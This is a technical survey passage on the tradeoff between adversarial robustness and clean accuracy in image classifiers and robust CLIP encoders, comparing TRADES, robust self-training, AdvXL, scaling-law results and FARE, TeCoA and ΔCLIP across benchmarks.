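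With p = 0.95, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. If η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore learns to use the average.

An attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. The average then centres on −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that relies on this feature alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is 4.9 points lower than that of the classifier that averages the weak features.

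Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the share of examples whose strong feature is right. Suppose p is 95% and clean accuracy is 99%. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. An attacker then reverses the weak features in the other 95% of examples. These now look exactly like clean examples of the opposite class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier gets at least four-fifths of them wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The limit would be lower if the classifier made some of its clean errors on other examples. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% clean accuracy it is 95%.

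More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. Whether photographs resemble this task is a separate question.

### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors a classifier makes under attack into two kinds:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

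The natural error R_nat is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that the attacker can push across a decision boundary. The boundary error therefore equals the clean-robust gap.

On ImageNet at 4/255, FARE⁴ has a natural error of 29.2% and a boundary error of 35.4%, while ΔCLIP has 25.2% and 14.8%. ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is 24.6 points higher, and 20.6 of those points come from having fewer images near a boundary.

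The formula holds for every classifier, so it does not prove that reducing one error must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues showed with a simple example that this can happen. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. The best ordinary classifier labels every input correctly, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that labels every input positive scores 50% on both ordinary and robust accuracy.

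They also turned the two errors into a training objective called TRADES:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here the sign of the score f(X) is the predicted class, Y is the label (+1 or −1), and φ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term favours correct answers on unmodified images, and the second favours giving the same answer before and after an attack. λ controls the balance between them. The third term of PMG-AFT serves the same purpose as the second term here.

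### Do photographs of different classes come close enough to conflict?

The alternating strips force a conflict because inputs from different classes are close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance for real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. On CIFAR-10, every test image differed from every training image of another class by at least 56/255 in some colour value, seven times the usual budget of 8/255. On Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, the smallest such difference was 57/255.

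Yang and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget r. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest image. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the image's own class remains the nearest. A tie is possible at exactly r, but the measured distances are well above 2r. They concluded that the tradeoff results from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

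Yang and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is the single largest difference among thousands of colour values, so almost any two photographs are far apart, whatever their classes. Examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would also be far apart. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest of a billion pairs with opposite labels would differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yet the tradeoff is certain on that task. So a large distance between the available images does not show that the features a classifier needs for new images are hard to attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

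A robust classifier may also exist but not be learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with a theorem called "No Free Robustness", about a family of tasks that all have a perfectly robust classifier. An algorithm can learn perfect clean accuracy on these tasks from examples, but learning to be robust takes more data.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support the view that generalisation is the problem. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images, and 93.5% of them under a ten-step PGD attack, so it evidently had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on those images. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network scored 93.8% on clean test images, so the 10.3-point loss in clean accuracy appeared almost entirely on new images.

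Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reduced a TRADES network's loss from 4.0 points to 2.6 and raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the loss shrank only from 8.3 points to 7.4.

### Too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) explains how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists and every added example has the right label.

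Their explanation starts with linear regression. Suppose the true rule multiplies three features by the weights (1, 0, 1) and adds the results. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the regression returns the one with the smallest norm, (0, 0, 1). Now add the example (1, 1, 0), which also has the correct output 1. The smallest-norm weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second has a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

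In adversarial training, attacked images correspond to the added example. Once the examples cover every direction, the learner finds the true weights and the extra error disappears. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew.

Earlier results from Tsipras and colleagues seem to show the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy only with more images. A theoretical result from Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two findings. As the amount of data increases, the accuracy loss first grows and then shrinks to zero if the attacker is weak, but it never disappears if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label.

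Unlabelled images are an easy way to get more data. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier first labels them, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the tradeoff in their regression setting. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack. The accuracy losses below are relative to an ordinary network trained on the same images.

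| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust | Clean accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.2% | 0.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% | 7.9 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% | 11.2 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% | – |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% | 4.6 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% | 6.7 |

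The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy by about 40% and also improved robustness. Without them, robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher with TRADES than with adversarial training, but clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

### AdvXL and the effect of scale on ImageNet

*Generalist++* (2025) gives a rough idea of the loss on ImageNet without extra data. A ResNet-50 trained with standard adversarial training at 4/255 reached 64.0% clean accuracy, about 12 points below the original ResNet-50's 76.2%. The paper's method, which combines adversarial and non-adversarial training, raised clean accuracy to 65.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points.

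Scale has made a much larger difference. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* tested larger networks, more varied images and longer training with AdvXL, the recipe that ΔCLIP later adapted. Like ΔCLIP, AdvXL trains first on small images with few PGD steps and then briefly on larger ones, and it matches web images to their captions using a frozen text encoder. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. Every model also trained on ImageNet.

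| Model | Added data | Samples in first stage | Clean | Robust | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% | 1 |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% | 3 |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% | 11 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% | 3 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% | 7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% | 16 |
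| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% | 77 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, by 10.3 and 15.7 points from the first row to the last. A larger network alone produced smaller gains, especially in robustness. ViT-H/14's robust accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than ViT-L/16's when both were trained only on ImageNet.

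One pair of rows separates the effect of image variety from that of the amount of training, which the CLIP encoder comparisons could not do. Adding ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images in 19,000 classes, raised ViT-L/16's clean accuracy by 1.0 point and its robust accuracy by 1.4 points, with the same number of samples processed. Tripling the first stage of training then added another 1.4 and 2.2 points, respectively.

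After some final training on 336-pixel images, ViT-H/14 and the larger ViT-g/14 both reached 83.9% clean accuracy. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack were 69.8% and 71.0%, while the best earlier model in the paper's comparison had 59.6%.

Ordinary models also improve with more data, so rising clean accuracy does not show that the loss has disappeared. The paper gives no non-robust counterpart, so the loss has to be estimated from other models. CLIPA-H/14, the counterpart used for ΔCLIP, scores 81.8%, and Li and colleagues reached 83.0% with the larger CLIPA-G/14, but neither was trained on ImageNet labels. Wortsman and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on those labels raised the accuracy of OpenAI's 336-pixel ViT-L/14 by 9.6 points to 86.2%.

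That fine-tuned ViT-L/14 is 2.3 points more accurate than AdvXL's ViT-H/14, despite being smaller. An ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on AdvXL's data would probably be even more accurate, so a clean accuracy loss of 3 to 5 points seems plausible. The ResNet-50 lost much more, at 12 points, though the ordinary models used in the two estimates are not equally good counterparts.

Synthetic images can also supply the extra data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. This is about level with AdvXL's ViT-g/14, whose result has a standard error of 0.6 points because it was tested on only 5,000 images. Wu, Huang and colleagues also found that oscillations in the training loss led to overfitting, and proposed ways to reduce this.

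Some models set records on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust classifiers, by training on synthetic images. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether those images resemble the leaderboard's test images so closely that they inflate robustness scores. If so, some of the gains may not carry over to other images.

### A limit that people share

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far scale could go on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

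$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink with scale, but E does not. Converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips from 2024.

Their best network reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points below that of the ordinary self-trained network in the earlier table and about 6 points below that of the best ordinary classifiers, which are close to 100%. The gap between its clean and robust accuracy is still 20 points. On this dataset, scale has reduced the loss of clean accuracy much more than it has narrowed this gap.

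Part of the gap may be impossible to close. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network. Assuming they would have recognised all the other attacked test images, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. Based on their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

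The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose. Still, it weakens the argument that human vision proves that perfect robustness is possible. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features that models use.

Invalid images, whose original labels no longer fit after an attack, could also reduce clean accuracy. If an attack during training makes a horse look like a different animal, the network learns to call that animal a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training attacks create such images. They are probably rarer at the 1/255 to 4/255 budgets used for CLIP, but nobody seems to have measured how often they occur at those budgets.

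### Classifiers and robust CLIP encoders compared

The next table compares these losses with those of robust CLIP encoders. A negative number is a gain. "Elsewhere" means zero-shot datasets, which a classifier with a fixed label list cannot classify. AdvFLYP-full and ΔCLIP were trained on captioned web images, which have no class labels for measuring accuracy, so all their results are in the last column.

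| Model | Training images | Budget | Loss on the training distribution (points) | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, robust self-training | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabelled | 8/255 | 4.6 | – |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4/255 | About 12 | – |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 4/255 | Perhaps 3 to 5 | – |
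| TeCoA², ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | −5.3 | 13.1 |
| TeCoA⁴, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | −0.3 | 18.9 |
| FARE², ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, no labels | 2/255 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| FARE⁴, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, no labels | 4/255 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| AdvFLYP-full, ViT-B/32 | 1 million web pairs | 1/255 | – | 6.2 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 4/255, then 8/255 | – | 7.0 on ImageNet, 6.4 on nine others |

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned CLIP encoders seem to lose less accuracy than the ResNet-50. FARE⁴ lost only 4.5 points without the labels that helped TeCoA, but it also ended up less robust than RobArch-L, an earlier classifier in AdvXL's comparison with about a third as many weights. RobArch-L scores 73.5% on clean images and 48.9% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 70.8% and 35.4% for FARE⁴. RobArch-L processed 128 million attacked images in training, about 50 times as many as FARE⁴, so FARE⁴'s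 small loss may partly reflect how little adversarial training it had.

AdvXL's ViT-H/14 and ΔCLIP are a closer match, since they share an architecture, a web dataset and most of a training recipe. AdvXL's model is 9.1 points more accurate on clean ImageNet images and about 10 points more accurate under attack. Most of this advantage probably comes from training on ImageNet labels, since they raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ordinary encoder by a similar 9.6 points. The poor results of the label-tuned AdvXL-H encoder in LLaVA suggest that labels bring no such benefit on other tasks. An encoder's robustness on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle classes it has not trained on.

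### Which explanations extend to unseen classes

Error can be split into natural and boundary error for any dataset and any list of class names, but the boundaries depend on the list. Adding "dog" to "cat" and "truck" creates a new boundary close to many pictures of cats, so a small boundary error on ImageNet does not imply a small one elsewhere. Boundary error can also be small because the model misclassifies many clean images. FARE⁴'s boundary error on EuroSAT is only 7.1% because it classifies just 18.2% of the clean images correctly.

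The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe can occur in any dataset whose classes differ mainly in faint patterns. It probably occurs with textures, on which FARE⁴ and ΔCLIP lost about the same amount of accuracy, but probably not with car models, because ΔCLIP classifies most of them correctly even under attack. In their task, a classifier drops a feature because an attacker can reverse it. Their theory doesn't cover a loss specific to zero-shot use, in which TeCoA can drop a feature just because the training labels can be predicted without it, as in the aircraft example.

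Yang and colleagues' proof extends only partly to zero-shot classification. Their construction requires knowing which images belong to each class, but zero-shot classification provides only the class names. A similar construction works for embeddings. If all photographs in a set are more than 2ε apart, an encoder could match an attacked image to the nearest photograph and output that photograph's original CLIP embedding. Its FARE loss on the set would be zero, and its predictions there would match CLIP's for any list of class names. But this encoder would rely on stored photographs, so the method would not help with new ones.

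The explanation based on limited data is the most useful for CLIP, but the images must be relevant as well as numerous. Robust self-training works when the unlabelled images resemble the test images. FARE also takes its targets from a non-robust model, but its ImageNet photographs do not resemble satellite images or tissue samples. More images of the same kind may do little for clean accuracy on other datasets, where FARE's accuracy hardly changed when its training set grew from Tiny-ImageNet to full ImageNet. ΔCLIP trains on more varied web images and loses less accuracy on most datasets. But it still loses accuracy on ImageNet, whose everyday objects must be common in web images, so a shortage of relevant data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
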